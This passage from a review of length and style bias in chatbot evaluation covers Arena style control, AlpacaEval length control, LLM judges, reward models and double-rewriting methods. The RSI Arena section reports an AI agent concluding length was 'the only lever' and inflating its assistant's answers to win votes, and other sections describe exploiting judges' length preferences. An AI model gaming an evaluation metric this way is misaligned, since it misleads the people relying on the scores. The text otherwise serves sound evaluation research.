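| Length and markdown | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
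| Length only | 0.267 | | | |

Between equally strong models, an answer one standard deviation longer would win 56% of the votes, while an answer with one standard deviation more list items would win only 51%. Li and colleagues concluded that length was the dominant style factor.

The models in that ranking are now obsolete, but their changes in rank show how the method works:

| Model | No control | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
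|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Controlling for markdown moved Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o-mini further than controlling for length, even though length had by far the largest coefficient. A model's score changes by a feature's coefficient multiplied by how much the model's answers differ from its opponents' on that feature. If a model writes answers of ordinary length but rarely formats them, controlling for length will hardly affect its score. The markdown coefficients are also larger when the regression omits length, probably because long answers tend to contain more lists, so the markdown coefficients include some of the effect of length.

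### Tone, emoji and waiting time

Style control has been the leaderboard's default view since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). A dispute over Llama 4 the month before had shown why the operators might want to control for more than length and markdown. Meta had entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick in the arena. The operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The operators published more than 2,000 of the model's match-ups and changed their policies.

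Later that month, Arena extended style control to emoji and tone. It used Gemini 2.0 Flash to label the chatbot's tone in each conversation on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive, with instructions to ignore what the user had written. After this adjustment, Grok-3 and the experimental Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. Arena suggests that this happens when users ask a chatbot to "roast" them. In those conversations, the user asked for the insults, so the tone is part of the substance of the answer. A single coefficient for tone cannot distinguish such an answer from one that is rude for no reason.

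Scale AI, a company that sells data for training AI, runs a similar leaderboard and also controls for loading time. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found that users preferred answers that took longer to load. The report suggests that users may associate the wait with deeper thought, but that an unobserved confounder could also explain the pattern. Controlling for loading time alone moved the "thinking" version of Claude Opus 4.1, which reasons before it answers, from second place to seventh. If the extra reasoning improved its answers, the control lowered its rank partly for being better.

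Length also mattered on Chatbot Arena. Answers 2,000 tokens longer than the opposing answer won 67% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which often writes long answers, ranked first without style control and fourth with it.

### Thirteen features in a French arena

Compar:IA is a French government website that works much like Chatbot Arena. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analyzed its votes with a Bradley–Terry model that included thirteen features of the answers. Five describe formatting, one is length, and the other seven describe readability, vocabulary and sentence structure. The main analysis covers 127,092 votes on 116 models and leaves out ties. If a conversation continued after the vote, the researchers measured only the text the voter had already seen.

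With thirteen independent tests at the usual 5% level, there is almost an even chance of at least one false positive when none of the features matters. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each its own threshold. The threshold is 0.05 × 1/13 for the smallest, 0.05 × 2/13 for the second smallest, and so on. The largest p-value that falls below its threshold counts as significant, as do all the smaller ones. On average, this keeps false positives to about 5% of the significant results.

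Bold type and vocabulary variety had the most stable associations with winning. The researchers measured variety as the share of different words within each stretch of 50 words, which hardly depends on the length of the answer. One standard deviation more variety was associated with 16.8% higher odds of winning, compared with 11.0% for bold type and 8.3% for length. Even the largest of these effects is modest, since 16.8% higher odds in an even contest mean winning 54% of the votes. The researchers standardized the plain difference between the answers instead of (A − B)/(A + B), so the figures are not directly comparable with Arena's coefficients.

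The figure for bold type depends heavily on which other variables are included. It was highest, at 29.1%, without the models' strengths, because models that use a lot of bold type also tend to win more. It fell to 20.4% with the strengths and formatting alone, and to 11.0% with the strengths and all thirteen features. None of these figures measures the effect of adding bold type to an otherwise unchanged answer.

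Length mattered much more for short answers. One standard deviation of extra length went with 44.6% higher odds of winning when the answers were shorter than the median, but only 6.3% when they were longer. One would expect this if voters wanted a complete answer and cared little about length beyond that.

The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten ranks. The live website uses its own style control, and turning it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. Controlling for style can therefore change which model appears best. These rank changes are much larger than those at the top of Chatbot Arena in 2024.

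### Two rounds of votes in RSI Arena

Huang and colleagues set up RSI Arena to test whether AI agents can train other language models. In the first stage, ten agents each spent up to six days turning the same base model into an assistant. People at a conference in San Francisco and online then compared the assistants' answers without knowing which assistant wrote which. In the second stage, each agent received the comparisons involving its own assistant, between 213 and 276 of them, along with the votes, and had three more days to improve it. People then voted on the new assistants in a separate arena. Both stages also included NVIDIA's own assistant, built from the same base model.

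The researchers used the same four style features as Li and colleagues and estimated new coefficients for each stage. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Votes | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage (795 votes) | 0.169 (−0.036 to 0.370) | 0.294 (0.118 to 0.485) | −0.007 (−0.190 to 0.174) | 0.223 (0.030 to 0.445) |
| Second stage (1,096 votes) | 0.394 (0.242 to 0.559) | 0.222 (0.065 to 0.366) | 0.117 (−0.016 to 0.252) | −0.007 (−0.162 to 0.164) |
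| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |

The length coefficient more than doubled between the stages, but this may be chance. By a rough calculation from the intervals, a gap at least this large would arise about 9% of the time if the true coefficient had stayed the same. Chatbot Arena's 2024 length coefficient also lies inside both length intervals, but its 2024 list coefficient lies below both list intervals, so lists seem to have mattered more to these voters than to those on Chatbot Arena. That comparison is still uncertain, because each coefficient is for a difference of one standard deviation, which may be bigger in one arena than in another.

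In the first stage, the longer answer won 72% of the votes that had a winner, but the confidence interval for the length coefficient includes zero. The longer answers often came from better assistants and probably had more lists and bold type, and the regression controls for those factors. Length predicted the winner well, but these votes are not enough to establish that it mattered once the other factors were held equal.

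Some agents noticed how voters reacted to length. One concluded from its votes that length was "the only lever" and changed its system prompt and training data to encourage longer answers. The median answer from the assistant trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash grew from 61 tokens to 508. Between the stages, this assistant gained 305 points on NVIDIA's assistant without style control and 172 with it, so style control removed less than half of the gain. The rest may be real improvement, since a 61-token answer is often too short to be useful. It may also include style effects that the four coefficients don't capture. On a set of 12 benchmarks, the same assistant closed only four percentage points more of the gap between the base model and NVIDIA's assistant.

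Style-controlled scores do not predict which answers voters will choose. In the second stage, NVIDIA's assistant and the one trained by GPT-6 Astra scored about the same with style control, at 1,054 and 1,061 points. But when Huang and colleagues ran 65 more comparisons between them, NVIDIA's assistant won 39 and lost 18. The adjusted scores estimate how the assistants would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting, but voters saw the answers as written.

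### Long answers that deserve to win

Li and colleagues hoped that style control would bring the scores closer to each model's "intrinsic ability", but warned that their analysis was observational. On the Elo scale, their length coefficient equals 43 points per standard deviation. Suppose two models write answers that are one standard deviation longer than their opponents'. Voters prefer the first model's answers because it uses the extra length to explain its reasoning more clearly, while the second model pads its answers and the padding misleads voters. Style control deducts 43 points from both, although only the second model's gain came from style.

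In the Compar:IA data, the change in a model's score after controlling for formatting had a correlation of −0.98 with the amount of formatting it used. Zilinskas and colleagues point out that this only confirms that the adjustment works as designed. Positive style coefficients will lower the scores of models with heavy formatting whether voters liked the formatting for its own sake or because it came with better answers, so the correlation doesn't show whether the adjustment is right.

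A better test compares the rankings with benchmarks that do not depend on votes. If style control mainly removed bias, the adjusted ranking should agree with them more closely. Zilinskas and colleagues found no sign of this. Across 38 models, the unadjusted ranking's correlation with an index of general capability was 0.717. Controlling for formatting lowered it to 0.703, and controlling for all thirteen features lowered it to 0.635. The formatting-controlled ranking also agreed slightly less with each of six other benchmarks, though chance could explain all of these differences. The test is limited because the index did not cover GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium, whose ranks changed a lot on the live site. Benchmarks may also not measure qualities that matter to users, such as clarity.

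The effects of any style feature left out of the adjustment remain in a model's strength score. For example, Chatbot Arena's four features do not include vocabulary variety, which was more strongly associated with winning than length was on Compar:IA. If voters simply enjoy varied wording, a model that uses it will score higher than its substance warrants. But varied wording may also come from specific and relevant detail, in which case the model deserves the higher score.

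The part of the vote that style features fail to predict is not a measure of substance, because it also includes unmeasured style, differences in taste and careless votes. Andy Liu (2026), in *chatbot arena analysis*, predicted the winners of 98,000 Chatbot Arena votes from eleven features of length, formatting and tone. Given one winning and one losing answer, the regression scored the winner higher 65.6% of the time. When the two models had similar overall win rates, the figure fell to 58.5%. Liu also reports a McFadden R² of 0.044 and interprets it to mean that style leaves about 96% of the variance in preferences unexplained. But McFadden's R² measures how much the features improve the probabilities that the regression assigns to the actual votes, which is not a share of variance.

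A single coefficient also averages over people and situations that may differ. Suppose length adds 0.5 to the log-odds for half of the voters and nothing for the other half. The fitted coefficient would be about 0.25, which corrects too little for the first group and too much for the second. On Compar:IA, bold type was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning when people voted after one question, but only 3.1% higher odds when they voted after continuing the conversation. Users chose whether to continue, so the two sets of conversations may have differed in other ways.

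The operators have adjusted the method as such differences appeared. In August 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, they returned the web search ranking to a plain Bradley–Terry model while they studied how style affects votes there. In May 2026, they added a term for a bias toward the answer on the left in one kind of vote. That correction is easier to defend than one for length, because an answer's position on the screen does not affect its quality.

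Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the adjusted and unadjusted rankings side by side, so readers can see how much a model's place depends on the adjustment. To test whether formatting itself wins votes, they propose showing voters the same answers with formatting added or removed at random. LMSYS had announced plans for randomized trials of length and markdown in 2024. If formatting mainly helps people navigate an answer from an unfamiliar model, Zilinskas and colleagues expect it to change more votes after one question than after a longer conversation.

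## Length control when the judge is a language model

People cast the votes on Chatbot Arena, but most experiments on AI debate use a language model as judge. Developers can query such a judge thousands of times and keep whatever wins, so they can exploit a preference for length much faster than they could with human voters.

AlpacaEval is an automatic benchmark for chatbots. GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 questions with those of a fixed baseline model and gives the probability that it prefers the tested model's answer. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate. The designers did not control for length at first because human raters had also favored longer answers, but it turned out to be easy to raise a model's win rate by making its answers longer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) therefore estimates what the win rate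 would be if the tested model's answers were as long as the baseline's.

### Predicting the verdict at equal length

They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

log-odds that the judge prefers model m = (θ_m − θ_b) + φ_m · tanh(d) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x.

The first term is the general advantage of model m over the baseline b. In the second, d is the difference in length between the two answers, in standard deviations, and φ_m is the weight on length. The tanh function levels off toward −1 and 1, so each further increase in length counts for less. In the third, γ_x describes how hard question x is for the baseline, and ψ_m − ψ_b lets model m's advantage vary with that difficulty. Including this term makes the other estimates more precise, because some of the variation in the verdicts comes from the questions.

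Suppose a model has a general advantage of −0.4 and a length weight of 0.8, and the question term is 0. If its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, length adds 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61 to the log-odds, and the model has a 55% chance of winning. A second standard deviation raises that only to 59%. To control for length, Dubois and colleagues set the length difference d to zero, which leaves log-odds of −0.4 and a 40% chance of winning. They predict the chance of winning this way for each of the 805 questions and average the results.

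Chatbot Arena's style-controlled score is the model's fitted strength on another scale. The AlpacaEval score is instead an average of predicted probabilities, which can differ from the probability given by the average log-odds. If the log-odds at equal length are 2 on one question and −1 on another, the chances of winning are 88% and 27%, which average about 58%. The average log-odds of 0.5 corresponds to 62%. Averaging the probabilities keeps the score readable as a win rate, and the baseline always scores 50% against itself.

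Chatbot Arena fits one length coefficient for all models, whereas AlpacaEval fits a separate one for each. Under AlpacaEval, a model whose longer answers win more often therefore gets a larger correction, even if those answers win because they explain more. Dubois and colleagues treat length as a mediator, a step through which the choice of model affects the verdict, and remove all of the effect that passes through it.

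### Brief and wordy versions of the same model

To see how easily developers could game the benchmark, Dubois and colleagues told models either to be as concise as possible while still giving all the necessary information, or to answer with as much detail as possible. The models are now obsolete, but the results show what the adjustment does. Each cell gives the win rate before and after length control:

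| Model | Told to be brief | No instruction | Told to be detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% → 41.9% | 50.0% → 50.0% | 64.3% → 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% → 18.2% | 15.7% → 25.3% | 24.4% → 30.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% → 23.0% | 18.3% → 23.7% | 24.6% → 23.2% |

A one-sentence instruction to be detailed rather than brief could raise GPT-4 Turbo's win rate by 41 points before the length adjustment and by 10 points after it. After the adjustment, the difference almost vanished for Mixtral, but Claude 2.1 still scored 12 points higher when told to be detailed. The regression may have removed too little of the length effect, or the brief answers may have left out something useful, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

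Length control also raised the ranking's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the increase was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Chatbot Arena did not yet control for style, so its ranking still reflected voters' preference for length. The increase suggests that GPT-4 Turbo's reaction to length had made its ranking differ more from human opinion, but it doesn't show that the new ranking was free of length effects.

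A developer could also exploit the correction. Dubois and colleagues took GPT-4's answers and cut almost all of them to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The short answers lost, but a simple regression attributed their losses to length and predicted that they would have done well at full length. The win rate was 3.7% without length control and 25.9% with it. Dubois and colleagues then added a penalty for large length weights, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model first and to length only afterward. This reduced the manipulated score to 12.2%, still more than three times the score without length control.

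Another option is to match the lengths before judging. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes a version of AlpacaEval, introduced by Hu and colleagues, that compares each answer with a reference answer of similar length. A word limit in a debate has a similar effect.

### Controlling markdown as well as length

Arena-Hard is a benchmark of 500 difficult questions from Chatbot Arena users. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo compare each model's answers with a baseline's, showing it each pair in both orders. They then added Chatbot Arena's four style terms to the model that turns the verdicts into scores.

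The ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena's style-controlled ranking was 0.949 without style control and 0.986 with it. Some of this gain comes from adjusting both rankings in the same way. When Li and colleagues compared two unadjusted rankings, the correlation was already 0.967.

They also gave three models different instructions about style. The table shows their scores before and after style control:

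| Instruction | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 → 41.7 | 78.6 → 75.5 | 23.1 → 33.2 |
| Explain in as much detail as possible | 53.5 → 39.8 | 80.0 → 71.2 | 25.6 → 28.9 |
| Use as much markdown as possible | 44.9 → 34.9 | 74.5 → 69.3 | 22.0 → 27.9 |
| Never use markdown | 37.5 → 39.9 | 61.7 → 62.5 | 18.0 → 30.4 |

Asking for detail raised all three models' scores before style control and lowered them afterward. Li and colleagues conclude that developers cannot game the adjusted scores through length or markdown. But if the instruction had changed only style, and the adjustment had removed only the effect of style, the scores in the first two rows would be equal after control. Instead, the detailed versions scored two to four points lower. Either the adjustment deducts too much, or the longer answers really were slightly worse.

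Gemini lost 17 points when told not to use markdown, and style control closed only four points of that gap. The instruction may have made the answers worse, since some technical material is hard to present without formatting. A coefficient shared across models may also underestimate how much formatting helped Gemini.

### Facts, safety and the judge's criteria

Agreement with human voters doesn't show that a judge rewards accurate or safe answers. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) compared judges' preferences with benchmarks that have known right answers. Across eight leading models, two such benchmarks, LiveBench and HELM, had a correlation of 0.94 with each other. Arena-Hard, which uses a language model as its judge, had correlations of only 0.51 and 0.40 with them. Chatbot Arena, which uses human votes, had somewhat higher correlations of 0.65 and 0.68.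 Eight models is a small sample, and a benchmark of users' questions may legitimately measure something different from LiveBench and HELM.

A comparison of models before and after training is more direct. Feuer and colleagues took three models and trained each further on preference data, which teaches a model to favor the better of two answers:

| Starting model | Change in Arena-Hard score | Change in world knowledge | Change in safety |
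|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie | +22.8 | −1.8 | +5.0 |
| Tulu | +8.1 | −1.0 | +0.4 |
| UltraChat | +4.6 | −1.8 | +0.6 |

In all three cases, the judge's scores rose and factual knowledge fell, but safety improved. It improved most for the model with the largest gain on Arena-Hard. These cases therefore do not fully support the abstract's claim that judges' preferences do not correlate with safety.

Feuer and colleagues also asked judges to rate answers on five criteria as well as overall. Across the models, and averaged over four judges, style ratings had a correlation of 0.999 with the overall score. The correlations were 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness. They conclude that judges weight the criteria unequally without being told to.

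However, correlations are weak evidence of how much weight a judge gives each criterion. A judge may rate an answer's style higher because it has already decided that the answer is better. Safety ratings hardly varied between most models, so they could not correlate strongly with the overall score even if the judge gave safety a lot of weight. A correlation of 0.88 for correctness also does not suggest that judges ignore correctness. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) later proposed a measure of how much of a judge's overall verdict the stated criteria explain.

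The rewriting experiment in *Style Outweighs Substance* is more informative. The researchers altered all of one model's answers, one type of change at a time, and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again. Making the answers sarcastic cut the score by 96%, and compressing them cut it by 63%. Changing one important fact in each answer cut it by only 13%, not much more than making the wording repetitive (8%).

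These percentages don't show whether style or facts matter more, because sarcasm affects every sentence while the factual change affects only one. Compression may also remove explanations, even when the instructions say to keep every factual claim. The small penalty for errors is still worrying, but the judge may not have known the correct fact. In a debate, the opponent would have an incentive to point out the mistake.

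### Padding a good answer and cutting a complete one

Soumik's two sets of answer pairs, one made by padding answers and the other by cutting them short, can separate length from quality. In both sets the longer answer is about 2.7 times as long as the shorter one, but it is better only in the set made by cutting.

A judge could respond in four basic ways. Soumik describes the first three, and the last follows from the same logic:

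| What the judge responds to | Padded pairs | Cut pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Length only | Prefers the longer answer | Prefers the complete answer |
| Quality only | Calls a tie or slightly prefers the shorter answer | Prefers the complete answer |
| Neither | No preference | Right about half the time |
| Brevity only | Prefers the shorter answer | Prefers the cut answer |

A judge that chooses the complete answer in the cut pairs is neither indifferent nor simply favoring brevity. This doesn't prove that it recognizes quality, because the first two rows have the same result for these pairs. If the judge also favors padding, length alone could explain both results.

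Another of Soumik's tests helps here. The judges also read 200 pairs from LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better and the other has superficially attractive features. The next table puts these results beside those for the padded and cut pairs. A positive padding score means that the judge leaned toward the longer answers:

| Judge | Padding score | Chose the complete answer | Correct on LLMBar |
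|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | 88% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% | 73.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% | 74.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had nearly the strongest preference for padding and the best result on LLMBar. It also preferred the longer answer much more consistently when that answer was complete than when it was padded, at about the same length ratio. A judge can therefore favor length and still recognize quality, though Llama had a similar preference for padding and was right far less often on LLMBar.

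In a debate, such a preference will matter most when the judge finds the two cases about equally convincing.

The padding scores are rough estimates. On 50 pairs, chance can move a score by up to about 0.28 in either direction, so Claude's slight bias against padding may not be real. In 16 of the pairs, the model that was supposed to expand the answer shortened it. Soumik kept these pairs and scored them by actual length, so nearly a third of the set does not compare an answer with a padded version of itself.

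The judge's instructions also affect the result. When Soumik asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's padding score rose from −0.04 to 0.26 and Claude's from −0.12 to 0.06. A longer prompt that also included scoring criteria raised Claude's score to 0.14. The same prompt increased Claude's agreement with human preferences on another benchmark, MT-Bench, from 58.0% to 69.5%, so making a judge agree more with people does not necessarily make it less susceptible to padding.

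### Newer judges

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For every judge, the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between the two answers was below 0.011 on MT-Bench. They conclude that length bias is now much less of a practical concern, but they used only one set of instructions and turned off the models' built-in reasoning.

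This result is hard to reconcile with the padding test. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3-70B clearly preferred padding in that test, but their correlations here were just 0.003 and 0.001. The tests measure different things, since MT-Bench answers differ in quality as well as length, and the effects of quality and length could offset each other. But it would be surprising if they did so almost exactly for 21 judges. Even unrelated quantities would typically show correlations of about 0.02 by chance in 2,391 comparisons. One possible explanation is that the calculation combined the two presentation orders without reversing the length difference, which would cancel out a real preference. A padding test on the same judges would be better evidence.

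Reward models, which score answers during training, also differ in how they respond to length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them on school mathematics problems, varying whether the correct solution was concise or wordy. A model based on DeBERTa chose correctly 49.5% of the time when the correct solution was concise and 83.7% when it was wordy. AllenAI's Llama-based model had the opposite bias, choosing correctly 81.2% of the time when the correct solution was concise and 56.2% when it was wordy. Their average accuracies differ by about two points, so overall accuracy would hide these biases.

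A judge's inconsistency between runs is another source of error. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 judge the same pairs of answers several times on the current version of Arena-Hard, whose official configuration now includes style control. With identical instructions, the total score moved by only about one point between runs, but the outcome changed on 21.2% of questions. Among questions the judge had called a tie in another run, 43.4% changed.

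One question came with three worked examples, so Yorke could run both programs on them. One program failed all three and the other passed them all. In May the judge gave a decisive win to the program that failed, and in August, with the same instructions, it reversed its verdict. A single verdict per pair is therefore a poor way to measure a small preference, especially in a padding test, where the right verdict is usually a tie.

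## Rewriting a text twice to isolate one feature

A content-preserving rewrite isolates a feature only if nothing else changes. Language models do most of this rewriting, and they rarely change only what they are told to change. A model asked to shorten a speech may also fix its typos, make its tone more formal and drop a fact. The judge then reacts to all of these changes.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) correct for this in *RATE* by rewriting each text twice. They designed the method for reward models used in training, but note that it also works for a judge that compares two answers.

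### One rewrite or two

Suppose we want to know how much a reward model favors length. The naive method subtracts the average score of short texts from that of long ones, so any other difference between the two groups affects the result. Single rewriting avoids this problem by comparing each text's score with that of a version rewritten to the opposite length, but the rewriter also makes changes that weren't requested. In double rewriting, the rewriter then changes the length of its own rewrite back. We compare the scores of the two rewrites because both reflect the rewriter's habits.

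Let R(y) be the score of text y, S(y) a shortened version and L(y) a lengthened one. The effect of length is

- R(L(S(y))) − R(S(y)) for a text that starts out long, and
- R(L(y)) − R(S(L(y))) for a text that starts out short.

In the invented scores below, every original contains typos that cost it one point, and the rewriter always corrects them:

| Original | Score of original | After one rewrite | After two rewrites | Effect of length, single rewriting | Effect of length, double rewriting |
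|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 5.0 | 5.6 (short) | 6.0 (long) | 5.0 − 5.6 = −0.6 | 6.0 − 5.6 = 0.4 |
| Short | 4.0 | 5.8 (long) | 5.0 (short) | 5.8 − 4.0 = 1.8 | 5.8 − 5.0 = 0.8 |

For the long text, single rewriting makes length appear to hurt, because the short version gained more from the corrected typos than it lost from being short. Double rewriting compares two texts without typos and shows that length helps.

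Reber and colleagues define three averages. The average over texts that have the feature (the effect on the treated, or ATT) describes how much those texts owe to it. The average over texts that lack it (the effect on the untreated, or ATU) describes how much they would gain from it. The average over all texts (the average treatment effect, or ATE) weights the other two by the number of texts in each group, n₁ and n₀:

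ATE = (n₁ × ATT + n₀ × ATU) / (n₁ + n₀).

With 75 long texts and 25 short ones like those in the table, double rewriting gives an overall effect of 0.5 and single rewriting gives 0. With 50 of each, both methods would give 0.6, because the typos bias the single-rewrite estimates for long and short texts in opposite directions and the biases cancel. A researcher needs the ATT to find out whether long speeches win because of their length, and the ATU to find out whether short speeches would gain from padding.

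### Tests with a known answer

To check the method, Reber and colleagues added typos to movie reviews, but only to those that started with a vowel. A reward model should give lower scores for typos and ignore the first letter, so the true effect of starting with a vowel should be near zero. One review began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with "Great" and also corrected the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. A second rewrite, which restored the initial vowel, began "It was great" and also scored −5.6. For this review, the estimated effect of the vowel is therefore −2.0 with single rewriting and zero with double rewriting. Across the dataset, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative as the researchers added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

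In a second test, they measured the effect of length on a program that classifies reviews as positive or negative, whose output should hardly depend on length. They varied the sample until every positive review was long and every negative one was short. The naive estimate changed a lot with the sample. The single-rewrite estimate stayed near zero but became steadily more negative, and the double-rewrite estimate didn't change.

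A third test measured the effect of helpfulness on the scores from a reward model called ArmoRM. The true effect was unknown, but it should not have depended on how often helpful answers were also complex. The naive estimate rose as the two features became more closely linked, while both rewriting methods gave nearly constant estimates.

### How much of the length effect remains

Reber and colleagues then studied several leading reward models. The naive method gave much larger effects than double rewriting for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. The researchers suggest that the "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artifact of naive comparisons. One of the models was an attempt to remove biases, including length bias, from another model in the study. The double rewriting results suggest that this attempt reduced length bias less than the naive comparison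 implied, and may have made the model penalize complexity.

The paper's appendix prints ArmoRM's scores for eight randomly chosen answers from a forum where people ask for simple explanations. Four started out long and four short. The three methods give these effects of length:

| Method | Long answers | Short answers | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | | | 0.014 |
| Single rewriting | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.019 |
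| Double rewriting | 0.000 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The original scores ranged from about 0.08 to 0.14, so an effect of 0.019 would be substantial and one of 0.002 negligible. Eight answers are too few to establish either effect, but they show where the difference comes from. One short answer, about video games, was carelessly written, mostly in lower case, and scored 0.117. The longer version was tidy and scored 0.155. When GPT-4o shortened that version, the result was still tidy and scored 0.147, so most of the gain came from changes other than length.

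### When the errors do not cancel

Double rewriting depends on two assumptions. The first is that the rewriter's unrequested changes follow the same pattern in both directions. The second is that their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of the feature and the unchanged content:

score = f(feature, unchanged content) + g(unrequested changes).

For a text that starts out long, the double-rewrite difference is then f(long) + g₂ − f(short) − g₁, where g₁ and g₂ are the effects of the unrequested changes in the first and second rewrites. If g₁ and g₂ have the same average, they cancel over many texts and leave f(long) − f(short). The estimate for any single text can still be wrong.

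Correcting typos fits the first assumption because GPT-4o does it whether it is lengthening or shortening a text. Adding facts may violate that assumption. If the rewriter adds a supporting fact whenever it lengthens a text and removes one whenever it shortens a text, the longer version always has more evidence, and double rewriting counts the effect of that evidence as an effect of length. A fact that is lost in the first rewrite and never restored does less harm, because neither of the compared texts contains it.

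Some features are hard to change without changing a claim. One answer in the sentiment experiment listed what a criminal justice degree is "able to" do for a student. GPT-4o made it negative by writing "unable to", and the score fell from 0.107 to 0.039. The second rewrite restored the claim, and the score rose to 0.109. Single and double rewriting both give an effect of about 0.07, but this is the effect of reversing the answer's claim, not of changing its sentiment alone.

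The second assumption fails if, for example, typos lower a formal text's score more than a casual text's. The assumption is more plausible for a judge's verdicts if the researcher measures effects in log-odds instead of percentage points.

Reber and colleagues suggest varying how often the feature occurs with other features, as they did in their tests. If the estimate changes, the errors are not canceling. However, this check would miss a rewriter that always adds facts when it lengthens a text, because the error would be the same in every sample.

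*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used double rewriting to compare models' preferences with people's. The researchers added length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness to ordinary answers, and three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Overall, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. For reward models, disagreement was above 50% for jargon and vagueness but only about 15% for lists, which people liked too. Language-model judges chose the flattering version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time.

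The flattery result is easier to interpret as a reaction to style. In a sample pair for length, the short answer lists three benefits of exercise, and the long one adds a recommended 30 minutes a day and an explanation involving the hormone cortisol. A judge could reasonably prefer the long answer for the extra information. Making an answer vague replaces specific claims with general ones, so vagueness is not a surface feature.

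### Checking that the content survived

One safeguard is to keep the edit small. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to explain why a reward model prefers one answer to another, for example because it answers the question before giving context. To test an explanation, a second model adds that behavior to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the lower score rises and the higher score falls. This gives some of the protection of double rewriting, because if the rewriter's corrections tend to raise scores, they make the first half of the test easier to pass but the second half harder. For one reward model, 48% of the best explainer's explanations passed both halves, compared with 36% of GPT-4o's. If edits moved scores up or down at random, about 25% would pass.

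He and colleagues also had two language models rate the edits on 50 pairs from 1 to 10, where 10 meant a successful edit that left everything else unchanged. A plain request to make the change scored about 9.4 for additions and 8.0 to 8.4 for removals. Their procedure first finds the passages that show the behavior and tells the rewriter to work on those. It scored about 9.5 for additions and 9.2 to 9.3 for removals. Part of the improvement may come from discarding explanations that did not clearly distinguish the two answers, and one of the raters was the same model that did the rewriting.

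Even a small edit can change a text's substance. In one example from He and colleagues, a question asked why cattle can fly, and the lower-scoring answer included the confused claim that they have wings or the ability to fly. The rewriter inserted "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start, and the score rose from 0.3 to 3.0. The paper presents this edit as adding a direct answer before the context. But the edit also added a clear, correct answer to a text that had contradicted itself, so the reward model may have been responding to accuracy.

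Another safeguard is to ask people whether a rewrite kept the original content, though the result depends on what they check. *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (Chen, Greschner and colleagues, 2025) used language models to add emotion to short fallacious arguments. Annotators found that 89% of a sample of rewrites kept the original faulty reasoning. In the main study, people were worse at identifying the fallacies in the emotional versions but rated those versions only slightly more convincing. One of the paper's sample rewrites turns a claim to have experienced paranormal activity into a story about visiting a haunted hotel and capturing "compelling evidence". The rewrite keeps the fallacy, but the speaker now claims to have more evidence.

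For debate texts, software could check that a rewrite keeps every verified quote, name and number. A human reader would still have to look for added, missing or reversed claims. *VoirDire* (2026), which studies how to combine the verdicts of language-model judges, warns that a rewrite may pass such checks and still contain accidental changes. The paper separates changes to the quality being judged from other unintended changes and from the judge's own inconsistency.

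### Comparing with an ordinary paraphrase

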